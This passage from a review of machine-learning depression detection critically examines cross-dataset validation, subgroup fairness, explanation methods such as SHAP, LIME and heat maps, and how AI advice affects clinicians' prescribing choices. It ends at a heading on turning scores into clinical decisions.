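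Sensitivity also varied widely between studies, whose best results ranged from 0.25 to 1.00. The researchers estimated that more than 99% of this variation came from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The 95% confidence interval around the pooled sensitivity, 0.81 to 0.86, describes the average across such studies and doesn't predict the result of a new one.

When they looked for the source of these differences, they found that the best accuracy varied with the algorithm and the type of speech feature (p = 0.04 for each), but not significantly with dataset, language, sample size or validation method.

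The analysis of validation method compared ways of dividing data, such as a single held-out set or repeated cross-validation. Both methods can put the same speakers in the training and test data, and both can stay within a single dataset, so the analysis did not test the effect of speaker leakage or of moving to a new clinic. Speaker leakage made a 39-point difference for one of Yeh and colleagues' models. The result for sample size is also weak evidence, because most of the studies were small and few were large.

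### How often researchers test elsewhere

External validation means testing a finished model on independently collected data from other people. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found it in 12 of the 37 evaluations they reviewed (32%). Nine of these transferred a trained model to a second collection of recordings. Only three applied a model fixed in advance to a newly recorded group of patients, which is stronger evidence.

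The samples were also small, with a median of 118 people. If half of them were depressed, a measured sensitivity of 84% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 93%, without accounting for any change of setting.

The reviewers rated each evaluation on five indicators: sample size, external validation, prospective data collection, testing in a working clinic or the community, and explainability. No evaluation met all five. The reviewers rated nine as having low readiness for clinical use, 24 as moderate and four as high. "Moderate" is a generous label, because an evaluation could earn it with 100 participants alone, as 12 of the 24 did, without external validation or real-world testing.

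Of the 37 evaluations, 23 used Chinese-language data, partly because the reviewers excluded DAIC-WOZ and other datasets with only self-reported labels. They found one evaluation that crossed both datasets and languages, and performance fell substantially in it.

### Faces in a German trial and American interviews

Sadeghi and colleagues tested whether facial models work outside the setting in which they were trained. They used E-DAIC and their German trial of 256 people with interview-based diagnoses. After excluding five people, they trained models on facial measurements from each dataset and tested them on the other.

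In the German session, participants first passively watched videos of themselves and emotional words on a phone. After a task that lowered their mood, they practised rejecting negative statements and affirming positive ones. The researchers had randomly assigned them to four groups of 64. One group reworded its thoughts aloud, one changed its facial expressions, one did both, and a control group matched shapes.

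The table shows transfer for seven combinations of phase and group, with severity scored by CCC (0 is no agreement) and classification by AUC (0.5 is chance). The models tested on E-DAIC were trained on everyone in the relevant German group.

| German phase and group | Severity, German to E-DAIC | Severity, E-DAIC to German | AUC, German to E-DAIC | AUC, E-DAIC to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, facial-expression group | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
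| Passive, control group | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Passive, everyone | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Positive statements, facial expression | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Negative statements, rewording and expression | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Negative statements, rewording | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Negative statements, control task | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The main result is an AUC of 0.70, from a model trained on all participants' passive phase. It was the best of 28 results in that direction, counting the versions with other labels and smaller training sets. Because the E-DAIC test set is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.54 to 0.86. When the researchers trained on only 80% of the German participants, the AUC for the same phase was 0.57. Such a large drop from a modest cut in training data suggests that chance played a considerable part in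 the 0.70 result.

Some results in the other direction look better, but each single-group result comes from 13 people or fewer. The model with a perfect AUC of 1.00 had a macro F1 of only 0.33, which is what a program gets by giving everyone in a balanced group the same answer. It scored every depressed person higher than every healthy one, but its threshold did not separate them. A clinic could correct this by choosing a new threshold, but it would need labelled recordings from its own patients.

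Severity predictions transferred poorly. The best German-trained model, in a version trained on 80% of the participants, reached a CCC of 0.21 on E-DAIC, but its average error was 8.87 points on a 24-point scale. A model trained on E-DAIC itself had a smaller average error, 5.39 points, but a CCC of only 0.08.

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that passive viewing produces the most transferable models, because deliberate expressions mask the subtler effects of depression. Their figures only partly support this. For transfer from E-DAIC to the trial, the average CCC was 0.17 for the passive set-ups and 0.13 for the active ones. For transfer from the trial to E-DAIC, it was 0.01 for the passive set-ups and 0.09 for the active ones. The 0.21 also came from an active task.

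The differences between groups in the passive phase are another reason for caution. Everyone did the same task in that phase, which came before the participants' training. Yet when the researchers trained and tested models within the trial, the CCC ranged from 0.00 in the rewording group to 0.31 in the facial-expression group. The researchers attribute the low CCC for all groups together (0.04) to mixing different tasks, but the task was the same for everyone in this phase. Chance variation between small groups is a simpler explanation.

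### Head movement in three countries

Gahalawat and colleagues tested their head-movement model on recordings from Germany (AVEC 2013), the United States (Pitt) and Australia (Blackdog). The table gives the best weighted F1 among the three sets of typical movements they tried, both for cross-validation within each dataset and for training on the other two.

| Dataset tested | Trained within the dataset | Trained on the other two |
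|---|---|---|
| AVEC 2013 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Pitt | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Blackdog | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Repeated recordings may explain part of the drop. AVEC has 150 videos of 82 people, and Pitt has 148 videos of 49 people. The paper does not state that each person's videos were kept in either the training set or the test set, so the model may have recognised some people from training. Blackdog has only one video per person, so this could not have happened there, but its score still fell by 22 points. The model was right for 53% of the Blackdog participants.

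The same paper cites an earlier system by Alghowinem and colleagues that used raw head-position measurements. After training on AVEC and Blackdog, the system had an average recall of 0.29 on Pitt, where guessing would give 0.50. A score this far below chance suggests that the movements linked to depression in the training data were linked to its absence in Pitt. Gahalawat and colleagues reached 0.68 on the same test, though with a larger sample.

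### Voices in another language and illness

Multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease of the central nervous system, can slow speech and make the voice harsh, so a model might misclassify these effects as signs of depression. In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) trained models on 135 English-speaking participants from the DAIC-WOZ dataset, then tested the models on 44 others from the dataset and on 50 Swiss German speakers with MS. The patients with MS described the weather and recalled a memory prompted by the word "grass". Their disability was mild, so this is a fairly easy test of whether MS causes the models to make errors.

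The paper reports an average recall of 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Recall rose to 74% when the model used only valence, an estimate of how positive a voice sounds. The researchers describe the 66% as moderate generalisation to people with MS. However, only four of the 50 patients scored above the cut-off for depression, and the reported rates are consistent with a test that combined the patients with the English speakers. In that combined group, 13 of the 17 depressed people were English speakers.

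The published rates allow a rough reconstruction of the results for the four depressed patients. The valence model detected all 13 depressed people in the English test set and 13 of 17 (76%) in the combined group. If the same trained model was used for both, as the paper's description implies, it detected none of the four depressed patients and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 46. Another model, which used three emotion scores, shows the same pattern, detecting 11 of 13 depressed people among the English speakers and 11 of 17 overall.

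The 74% is not evidence that the method works in MS, though four people are too few to establish that it fails. The researchers also note that they cannot separate the effects of language, recording conditions and illness.

### Training a model to ignore its surroundings

Domain-adversarial training is meant to reduce such losses. It is the method that Yeh and colleagues used, with mixed results, to hide speaker identity, but it can hide any domain, meaning a source of recordings such as a clinic, a dataset or a speaker. The main network minimises

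depression error − λ · domain error,

where λ sets how strongly it should hide the domain.

*Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2026) also treated each speaker as a domain. It tested a model that combines voice and words on interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of them clinically diagnosed with depression. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 93.2%, or about three more people classified correctly, but the gain was not statistically significant.

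All the interviews came from one dataset and followed the same fixed list of questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the method helps in another clinic or language. Testing that would require recordings from several clinics. The network would be trained to remove clinic-specific information, then tested on a clinic left out of training.

### Separating the causes of a drop

Differences in language, population, task, device and labels can each lower accuracy on a new dataset. Existing datasets often differ in all five, so researchers cannot tell from a single transfer score which difference caused a drop.

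Sadeghi and colleagues ran their transfer tests twice. The first run used diagnoses as labels in the German trial data and questionnaire scores in E-DAIC, and the second used a PHQ-8 cut-off of 10 in both. Models trained on the trial data and tested on E-DAIC had an average AUC of 0.62 with different labels and 0.64 with matching ones, so the label mismatch explains little of the poor transfer in this case.

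The phases of the German trial allow a clearer comparison of tasks, because the same people did every phase in one session. With all groups combined, the CCC for PHQ-8 severity was 0.04 in the passive phase, 0.14 while the researchers lowered participants' mood, 0.13 with negative statements and 0.09 with positive ones. All four values are low and too close together to rank the tasks.

The E-DAIC test set also changes the task by using a fully automatic interviewer. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* divided all the participants again at random to avoid differences between the official sets. This makes voice features easier to compare, but it also removes the kind of change in setting that a clinic would introduce. Even without that change, most of the 15 models had accuracies close to the 69% achievable by giving every participant the same answer, and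 the best reached 82%.

Depressed patients differ more from healthy volunteers than from people who are recovering. The Blackdog dataset contains patients and healthy controls, whereas everyone in the Pitt dataset had depression when they entered a treatment trial, so its "low-depressed" group consists of people in remission. Average severity also differs between datasets, with a mean PHQ-8 score of about 10 in the German trial and 7 in E-DAIC, so a model trained on the trial will tend to overestimate scores in E-DAIC.

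None of these experiments isolates the effect of language. Researchers could do so by recording bilingual people in both languages on the same day, with the same equipment and questions. The recordings would need to include Mandarin, where pitch cues may work differently.

**Device.** Researchers can isolate the device by recording the same speech on several devices at once, as in the noise tests described earlier.

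When a model performs worse on a new dataset but its AUC stays about the same, it still ranks people as well as before and needs a new threshold to correct its sensitivity or specificity. If the AUC falls, a new threshold will not restore the lost accuracy. Researchers should also train a model on the new dataset for comparison. On E-DAIC, the facial model that Sadeghi and colleagues trained locally had an AUC of only 0.58, so the move from Germany does not fully explain the poor results there.

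### Differences between groups of people

*Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* tested how much a voice model gained from the different rates of depression among men and women in DAIC-WOZ. The researchers reproduced a published model and then retrained it on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed men and women. Its F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.539. The training data shrank only slightly, from about 62 interviews to 56, so the model had probably relied partly on gender.

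Four versions of a second model, which worked directly on the sound wave, lost less or improved. Before balancing, their F1 for depressed people was higher among women (0.54 to 0.62) than among men (0.27 to 0.47). Balancing reversed this gap, with F1 of 0.50 to 0.60 among men and 0.42 to 0.47 among women. The validation set had only seven depressed women and five depressed men, so classifying one depressed man differently changes the sensitivity for men by 20 points.

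Most datasets are too small to detect even large differences in sensitivity between groups. The table shows how many depressed people researchers need in each group for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The last column assumes that 20% of the people recorded are depressed.

| Sensitivity in the two groups | Depressed people per group | All people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 | about 5,450 |
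| 80% and 70% | about 290 | about 1,450 |
| 80% and 60% | about 80 | about 400 |
| 80% and 50% | about 36 | about 180 |

E-DAIC has 31 women and 35 men labelled depressed. Even if researchers tested a model on all of them, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more between women and men. The dataset has six depressed people aged 18 to 25, too few to support any conclusion about young adults. Finding "no significant difference" between groups this small does not show that a system is fair.

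The best evidence on ethnicity comes from the app study by Lu and colleagues, in which the AUC was about 0.10 lower for Hispanic users than overall. Detecting a gap of that size between two groups would take about 145 depressed people and 580 others in each group. Many studies do not report basic facts about their participants. Of the 105 studies that Maran and colleagues reviewed, 34 reported participants' ages and 53 reported the share of women.

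Equal error rates across groups can also mislead when depression is more common in one group. *A Fair and Transparent Framework* therefore divides each group's error rate by that of a program that always gives the more common answer. On the DAIC-WOZ training set, always answering "not depressed" would be wrong for 39% of the women and 22% of the men. A system that was wrong for 20% of each group would nearly halve the error for women but barely reduce it for men. This calculation counts missed cases and false alarms equally.

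### Ordinary care and people's own phones

Only three of the 37 evaluations in the review by Muntean-Codrea and colleagues took place in a working clinic or the community. Lin and colleagues ran the most complete one. They tested their model on a separate group of patients, used smartphone recordings made in outpatient clinics and at home, and used SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Their study met four of the five readiness indicators.

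The large app study by Lu and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.779. The median was 0.861 among the 16 evaluations in the review that reported an AUC, but most of those were far smaller, and the labels and tasks differed. In the voice diaries of Emden and colleagues, the share of variance in depression scores explained by the best acoustic model corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.24.

Excluding recordings can make field results look better than they are. Maran and colleagues found that only 23 of the 105 studies analysed everyone who had enrolled, and that 85 gave too little information to show that the recording and the depression assessment were close enough in time. Symptoms can change over a few weeks, so a late questionnaire may not reflect the person's symptoms at the time of the recording.

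According to Muntean-Codrea and colleagues, no evaluation applied a fixed model to patients as they arrived, before anyone knew whether they were depressed. In such a test, developers would fix the software, threshold and quality rules in advance. The clinic would then record every eligible patient, and a clinician who had not seen the model's score would assess each patient soon afterwards. The results would include patients whose recordings failed.

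Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within five points in such a test takes about 250 depressed people. A clinic where 10% of patients are depressed would have to record about 2,500 people to reach that number, roughly 20 times the median sample in the review.

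## Explaining a prediction and testing the explanation

An accuracy test estimates how often a system is right across many people, but a clinician has to judge its prediction for one patient. If the system gives that patient a 0.65 probability of depression, the clinician needs to know whether that number reflects how the patient spoke and moved or something like a distant microphone. An explanation should help by identifying which parts of the input produced the result.

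Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) ask in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* what an explanation must enable a clinician, a patient or a healthcare organisation to understand and do. A clinician needs a claim to check, such as "long pauses raised the score", and can then consider whether tiredness or Parkinson's disease caused the pauses. Developers compare hundreds of explanations to find patterns that make no clinical sense. A patient who contests a result needs the measured values and the recording. A patient whose voice was measured as quiet can object that the phone was across the room, but only if they know that loudness affected the score.

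### Models with readable features

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow their arithmetic. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. If each extra standard deviation of pause length adds 0.5 to the sum, a patient whose pauses are two standard deviations longer than average has 2.7 times the predicted odds of depression of an otherwise identical patient with average pauses.

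Naming a model's input features does not make the model transparent. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* gave each of its models 15 named voice measures, but its best model was a neural network with more than a million weights. Some of the names are also more informative to a clinician than others. Anyone can hear the most influential measure, the delay before the participant answered a question, but nine of the other 14 were MFCC statistics that nobody can pick out by ear, such as the average second-order change in the sixth coefficient.

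The researchers picked those 15 measures with LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as the explanation. The researchers also picked 15 measures with SHAP, a method described below. The same network design was right for 82% of test participants with the LIME measures, 67% with the SHAP measures and 67% with 15 measures chosen at random. The gap between LIME and SHAP is about eight of 54 people, so chance may explain part of it. Still, the two standard methods disagreed enough about which features mattered to change the result.

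The researchers also retrained their models on shuffled labels. Only five of the 15 combinations of model and feature set did significantly better than the versions trained on shuffled labels. For the other ten, even an accurate explanation of how the model calculated its prediction could be useless to a clinician trying to understand a patient's depression.

### Shapley values

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which in game theory divide a payoff fairly among cooperating players. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction.

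A hypothetical model uses only pause length and loudness, and its prediction for one patient depends on which of the two it receives.

| Features the model receives | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 0.25 |
| Pauses alone | 0.45 |
| Loudness alone | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.65 |

Adding pauses first raises the prediction from 0.25 to 0.45, a gain of 0.20. Adding them after loudness raises it from 0.55 to 0.65, a gain of 0.10. The Shapley value of pauses is the average of these two gains, 0.15. Loudness adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the baseline of 0.25 and the prediction of 0.65.

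With more features, the calculation averages each feature's gain over every possible order:

Shapley value of a feature = average of (prediction with the feature − prediction without it).

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's prediction for every subset of features. Two features have four subsets, but the standard set of 88 voice measures has about 3 × 10²⁶, so software for complex models usually samples the subsets or uses shortcuts.

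Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other people's recordings. This can create combinations that no speaker would produce, such as long pauses with a high overall speaking rate. The choice of people also sets the baseline, which is the model's average prediction for them. If a patient's prediction is 0.65 and the baseline is 0.25, the features account for the difference of 0.40. If the baseline were a clinic's average of 0.40, they would account for only 0.25, even though the patient and the model were the same.

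In the example, loudness contributed most, and a clinician might conclude that the patient spoke softly. But a patient who spoke normally from farther away from the microphone could produce the same loudness value. The Shapley value would then correctly describe how the model used loudness but could mislead the clinician about the patient. Calculating it more precisely would not help, because measured loudness depends on distance as well as on how loudly the patient speaks.

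### Heat maps and attention weights

A network that works directly on video has no named features, so developers calculate how much each pixel contributes to the prediction and display the results as a heat map, also called a saliency map. In *Expresso-AI*, Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues (2023) did this for a network that estimates BDI-II scores from the AVEC 2014 videos. The network's average error was 6.6 points on the 63-point scale.

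Each input was a clip of 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, or 602,112 numbers. The researchers used DeepLift, an algorithm that compares the network's internal values for the clip with those for a neutral reference input. It then works backwards through the layers and divides the difference in output among the clip's numbers. Adding the contributions of the three colours at each pixel gives a heat map for each frame. Adding the contributions of all the pixels in a frame shows how much that moment contributed, and adding those around the mouth or eyes does the same for that region.

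The maps gave high scores to headsets and microphones. Moreno and colleagues suspect that people wearing them in the training data were more likely to have high depression scores. They do not report counting headsets at each severity level. They also do not report covering the headsets and rerunning the network, which would have shown how much the predictions depended on them. The maps still revealed a problem that the average error could not.

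The rest of the analysis is less convincing. The researchers compared each frame's contribution with the action units that OpenFace detected in it. Nose wrinkling (AU9) was most closely associated with predictions of severe depression, and smiling (AU12) was among the units most closely associated with low scores. They concluded that the network had learned expressions known from the depression literature. But the correlations came from clips of only 16 frames, covered only correctly predicted cases and had no significance tests, as the researchers acknowledge. Their analysis by facial region also discarded everything outside the face, including most of any headset, so readers would not learn about the problem from the regional figures alone.

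Attention weights are another common source of visual explanations. A network that uses attention gives each word or moment a weight when it combines information, and the weights add up to 1. They are easy to plot because the network already calculates them. But a large weight does not show whether the moment raised or lowered the score. In later layers, the numbers representing a moment also contain information from its neighbours, so a weight on one word may reflect something said earlier. Vyalla and colleagues also object that attention maps show only correlations.

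### Symptoms and named behaviours

Clinicians reason about symptoms, and some developers have tried to explain predictions in the same terms. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists nine symptoms of major depression. A diagnosis requires at least five of them over two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest.

*Towards Interpretable Depression Detection* (Länzlinger, Müller and colleagues, 2026) connects voice features to these symptoms with fixed rules. The software measures pitch, loudness and timing in 10-second windows and expresses each as a distance from the average. It reverses the sign where needed, so that flatter pitch, for example, raises a symptom's score. It then smooths the scores over time and applies a threshold to each symptom. A clinician can trace any output back to the measurements that produced it.

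The system covers only four of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression: depressed mood, loss of interest, psychomotor change and poor concentration. Its last step applies the DSM-5 rule of at least five symptoms, so in its present form it cannot indicate depression for anyone. The evidence for the links is also weak. In 64 DAIC-WOZ participants, the researchers tested whether flatter pitch, longer pauses, smaller changes in loudness and slower speech went with psychomotor change and poor concentration. They describe three of these predictions as supported and the one about loudness as partly supported, but "supported" means only that the association had the expected direction. None of the associations was significant after correction for multiple tests. If either direction were equally likely, at least three of four independent predictions would be right 31% of the time.

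BehavDep, a system that Hu and colleagues tested on social media videos, scores 45 named behaviours, such as "long pauses" and "low eye contact". In one example, the report for a person with a 74.2% probability of depression lists speech latency at 0.600, reduced blinking at 0.588 and long pauses at 0.555. To calculate each score, the system uses a language model to convert the behaviour's name into a row of numbers, converts the video into a similar row and measures how closely the two match. It does not time pauses or count blinks. The researchers had no labels showing which videos contained long pauses, and they state that the behaviours are not clinically verified indicators.

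The paper tests whether the scores affect the prediction by editing them and rerunning the rest of the system. Editing "slow speech" and "long pauses" together lowered F1 by 0.25 points. Editing "flat facial affect" and "reduced facial movement" lowered it by 1.84 points, and editing six behaviours at once lowered it by 4.58. The predictions depend on these scores to some extent, but this does not establish that a score named "long pauses" tracks pauses. The results also fit poorly with another analysis in the same paper, in which sound is the dominant channel and long pauses are one of the most influential cues.

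Comparing such explanations with the literature is a weak check, because the literature can support opposite findings. Hu and colleagues list reduced blinking as a sign of depression, while Moreno and colleagues cite increased blinking to interpret their network's attention to the eyes.

Vyalla and colleagues apply a similar idea to transcripts. Their system labels each utterance for eight kinds of psychological expression, such as hopelessness or fatigue, and an added module ranks nearby utterances as possible causes of an expression. The module placed an annotated cause among its top five candidates 99.0% of the time. However, it chose from at most ten utterances, five before and five after the one in question, so five random picks would include a single cause at least half the time. Searching later utterances for causes is also odd. The paper reports a cause in first place 46.1% of the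 time in its table but 55.6% in its text.

The researchers trained this module after the depression model was finished, and it has no effect on the prediction. It can suggest to a clinician how one remark led to another, but it does not explain why the system classified the person as depressed.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a prediction in a paragraph that cites pauses, posture and a remark about sleep, and the paragraph may read like a colleague's note. Fluent writing makes these explanations easy to use but their errors harder to notice. Researchers have checked them in several ways, which test different things.

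For DepressionAgent, Zhu and colleagues asked five psychiatrists, two junior and three senior, to review the system's reasoning on 30 vlogs. The psychiatrists judged whether the evidence was relevant, whether the reasoning was coherent, and whether particular steps, such as noticing that face and words conflicted, were reasonable. A step counted as reasonable if at least three of the five agreed. They faulted the system, for example, for treating watery eyes as emotional distress without properly considering other causes.

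*MLlm-DR* (2025) had three trained assessors rate 100 written rationales from 1 ("disagree") to 3 (the assessor would have made the same assessment). The scale doesn't separate agreement with the predicted score from agreement with the reasons for it, so an assessor might rate a poor rationale highly because they agreed with the score, or reject a careful one because they disagreed.

Checking an explanation against the recording is stricter than reading the text alone, because it can catch an invented pause or a misheard word that a reader would miss. In *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (2026), Chinese-speaking clinicians assessed explanations for 327 test samples. They scored whether each explanation identified speech characteristics linked to cognitive decline and whether the recording supported its statements. They also corrected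 the text, and the researchers measured how much of the original remained.

*A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025), which concerns social media posts, compares each explanation with the evidence in the post and with symptoms that annotators marked. A language model also rates the explanation's clarity and logic. The framework combines the three results into one weighted score, so clear, logical writing can partly make up for unsupported claims. A buyer should ask for the three results separately.

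An explanation may match the recording perfectly without describing what produced the score. The model could have based its score on the topic of conversation and then cited long pauses because such reports usually mention pauses. Developers can test this by editing the recording, for example by shortening the pauses, and running the system again. An unchanged score suggests that the pauses were not important to the prediction.

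### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* distinguishes faithfulness from clinical plausibility, because a heat map can highlight a region that makes sense to a doctor and still misrepresent what the prediction was based on.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls without the features that the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is how far it falls with only those features. In the Shapley example, loudness ranks first. Without loudness, the prediction falls from 0.65 to 0.45, so comprehensiveness is 0.20. With loudness alone, it falls to 0.55, so sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Developers should also remove randomly chosen features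 for comparison, because almost any damage to a recording may change the output.

Testing an explanation by removing part of the input is difficult with speech and video. Researchers often replace a stretch of sound with silence, but a pause in an interview may itself be a cue to depression. Blurring the mouth can make a person look as if they were wearing a mask. The test may then measure the model's response to an artificial recording. Editing one property, such as pause length or volume, keeps the rest of the recording natural.

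*All I Hear is Noise* shows why it is useful to retrain a model after explaining its predictions. Jouaiti and Ma calculated Shapley values for a classifier that separated people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, from other speakers in the TORGO recordings. The most important features described loudness. They suspected that the classifier was using loudness as a shortcut, so they set every recording to the same overall volume and trained it again. Its weighted F1 on full recordings rose only from 0.82 to 0.83, but the most important features were now the variability of a vowel resonance and of one MFCC.

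The explanation therefore helped find a suspicious feature, but removing that feature did not show whether the classifier had relied on a shortcut, because other features carried enough information to replace it. Some of that information could come from the disorder itself, since dysarthria alters loudness and articulation. The classifier's success on the silent parts of the recordings, reported earlier, is stronger evidence that recording conditions affected its results. The test group also included only about three of the 15 speakers.

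**Repeating with new random seeds.** Training a network begins with random choices, which are set by a number called the seed. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained the same wav2vec 2.0 classifier with nine seeds for each of three tasks: recognising a speaker's gender, recognising the speaker and identifying what a spoken command asked for. All the classifiers were at least 99% accurate and agreed on nearly every recording. The researchers then compared which 20% of the input each explanation marked as most important. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 20%.

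Even the most reliable of the four methods did not exceed 50% overlap on most tasks. LIME was barely above chance when it worked on very short stretches of sound, and adding up the contributions within each word did not fix this. Only altering whole words produced acceptable agreement, and only for spoken commands, where a few words determine the answer.

Shen and colleagues did not test depression. Pitch, pauses and voice quality are spread over a whole interview, so explaining a voice model for depression is probably more like explaining speaker recognition than explaining the recognition of a spoken command. The low overlap could mean that the explanation methods are noisy, or that the nine networks learned different cues that work equally well. The researchers assume that networks with such similar starting points and behaviour use similar cues. Either way, a product update could change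 the reasons a clinic is given for a patient's score, even if the score stays the same.

Explanations based on words appear more stable. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, a study of social media posts, reports an average correlation of 0.94 between the SHAP values of the 20 most important words across ten training runs. When the researchers deleted the words with the highest values, the model's confidence fell roughly in proportion to those values (r = 0.89). The deletion test is only partly independent of the explanation, because SHAP values already describe how predictions change when features are missing.

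If an explanation cites reduced smiling, trained coders who have not seen the explanation can rate the smiles in the recording. This check matters because software often mismeasures facial movements, as FaceReader did in the laboratory test by Manokara and colleagues. If the coders' ratings agree with the explanation, they confirm that the behaviour occurred, but a removal test is still needed to show that the model used it.

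Most depression studies do not test their explanations. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found some form of explainability in 16 of the 37 voice evaluations they reviewed, with SHAP in four. Their count includes plots of how recordings cluster, which do not explain any single prediction. They recorded only whether researchers had used an explanation method, so the share who also tested one is at most 43% and probably much lower. Checks on explanations are also inconsistent among the depression systems described above.

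| System | Explanation | Features removed or edited | Explanations repeated with new seeds | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno and colleagues | Heat maps | No | No | No, only with OpenFace |
| *A Fair and Transparent Framework* | Ranked voice measures | Retrained on the top 15 | No, only accuracy | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Scores for named behaviours | Yes | No, only accuracy | No |
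| Vyalla and colleagues | Ranked utterances | No | No | Yes, with annotated causes |
| Länzlinger and colleagues | Symptom scores from rules | No | Not applicable | Yes, with questionnaire answers |

### Effects on clinicians' decisions

A faithful explanation could still fail to improve care. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, were asked to choose antidepressants for patients in short written descriptions.

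Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with advice presented as the output of a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the advice themselves so that a third of it would be wrong. It came with no explanation, a placebo explanation, a list of four aspects of the patient's history or a set of prescribing rules of thumb. The placebo was only a statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnostic codes. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated each possible choice as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives the clinicians' average score, which was 0.357 without advice.

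| Explanation | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Aspects of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Correct advice did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, whatever explanation came with it. Wrong advice lowered the average score to 0.299. Wrong advice with a list of relevant features, the usual form of SHAP explanations, led to the lowest score, 0.262, which was significantly below the score without advice. The clinicians were about as confident in these choices as in the others.

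None of the explanations in the experiment protected clinicians from bad advice. The experiment does not establish that the list of features made wrong advice worse, because wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298 and the confidence intervals for wrong advice with and without the list overlap widely. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug in 34% of cases, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it, so any effect of a system will also depend on who uses it.

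Written cases differ from practice, where a clinician can ask the patient another question. The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model. Choosing a drug is also a different task from judging whether someone is depressed. A psychiatrist who has just interviewed the patient can compare a score with their own evidence, while a general practitioner reading the result of a phone recording may have much less evidence to compare it with.

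Evidence from elsewhere in medicine is mixed. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors were not significantly more likely to follow AI advice when it came with an explanation. Several found the features named in the explanations physiologically implausible. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which clear and clinically relevant explanations could increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones had no effect or reduced it.

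People can trust AI advice too much or too little. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice, right or wrong, and another study in which explanations reduced over-reliance in some circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that clinicians may also reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm. A study that reports only higher trust therefore cannot show whether an explanation helped. Researchers need to measure how often clinicians follow correct scores and how often they reject wrong ones.

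### Explanation or validation

Supporters of explainable AI argue that clinicians need explanations to obtain informed consent, make responsible decisions and account for them legally. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* presents these arguments but disputes that current methods can meet those needs. It objects that clinicians may take post hoc explanations, which a second algorithm produces for an existing model's output, as the reasons for one patient's prediction, which these methods cannot reliably supply. Two findings support this objection: LIME and SHAP disagreed on E-DAIC, and Shen and colleagues also found low agreement.

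In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter about the antidepressant experiment, McCradden (2021) emphasises helping clinicians to recognise and reject wrong predictions, and doubts that explainability lives up to its ethical ideal. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues left explainability out of their overall rating of clinical readiness and prioritised external validation and testing in real clinics. A system that identifies depression reliably in new clinics is useful even if nobody can say exactly how it does so, and explaining an inaccurate system clearly does not make it useful.

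However, validation can miss a network's reliance on headsets if the clinics in the study also gave them mainly to patients with severe symptoms. Heat maps could reveal that reliance before the system is used in a clinic that assigns headsets differently. Finding such flaws is the best-supported use of explanations in the field so far. It serves developers and auditors, who can examine many cases and test each suspicion with an experiment.

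It is not yet clear whether explanations help clinicians recognize wrong scores. A study could test this by having three groups of clinicians judge recorded interviews, one with no score, one with a score alone, and one with a score and an explanation. Some of the scores would be deliberately wrong. A fourth group could see the score with plain measurements, such as the patient's average pause length and the signal-to-noise ratio, but no claim about what caused the score. If that group rejected the largest share of the wrong scores, developers would do better to display the measurements than to refine the explanation.

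## From a score to a clinical decision

After a phone interview, a system gives a patient a 0.65 probability of depression. Somebody then has to decide whether to call the patient, book an assessment or do nothing. The right choice depends on both how common depression is among the people the clinic tests and what the clinic can offer the people it flags.

### What a flag means

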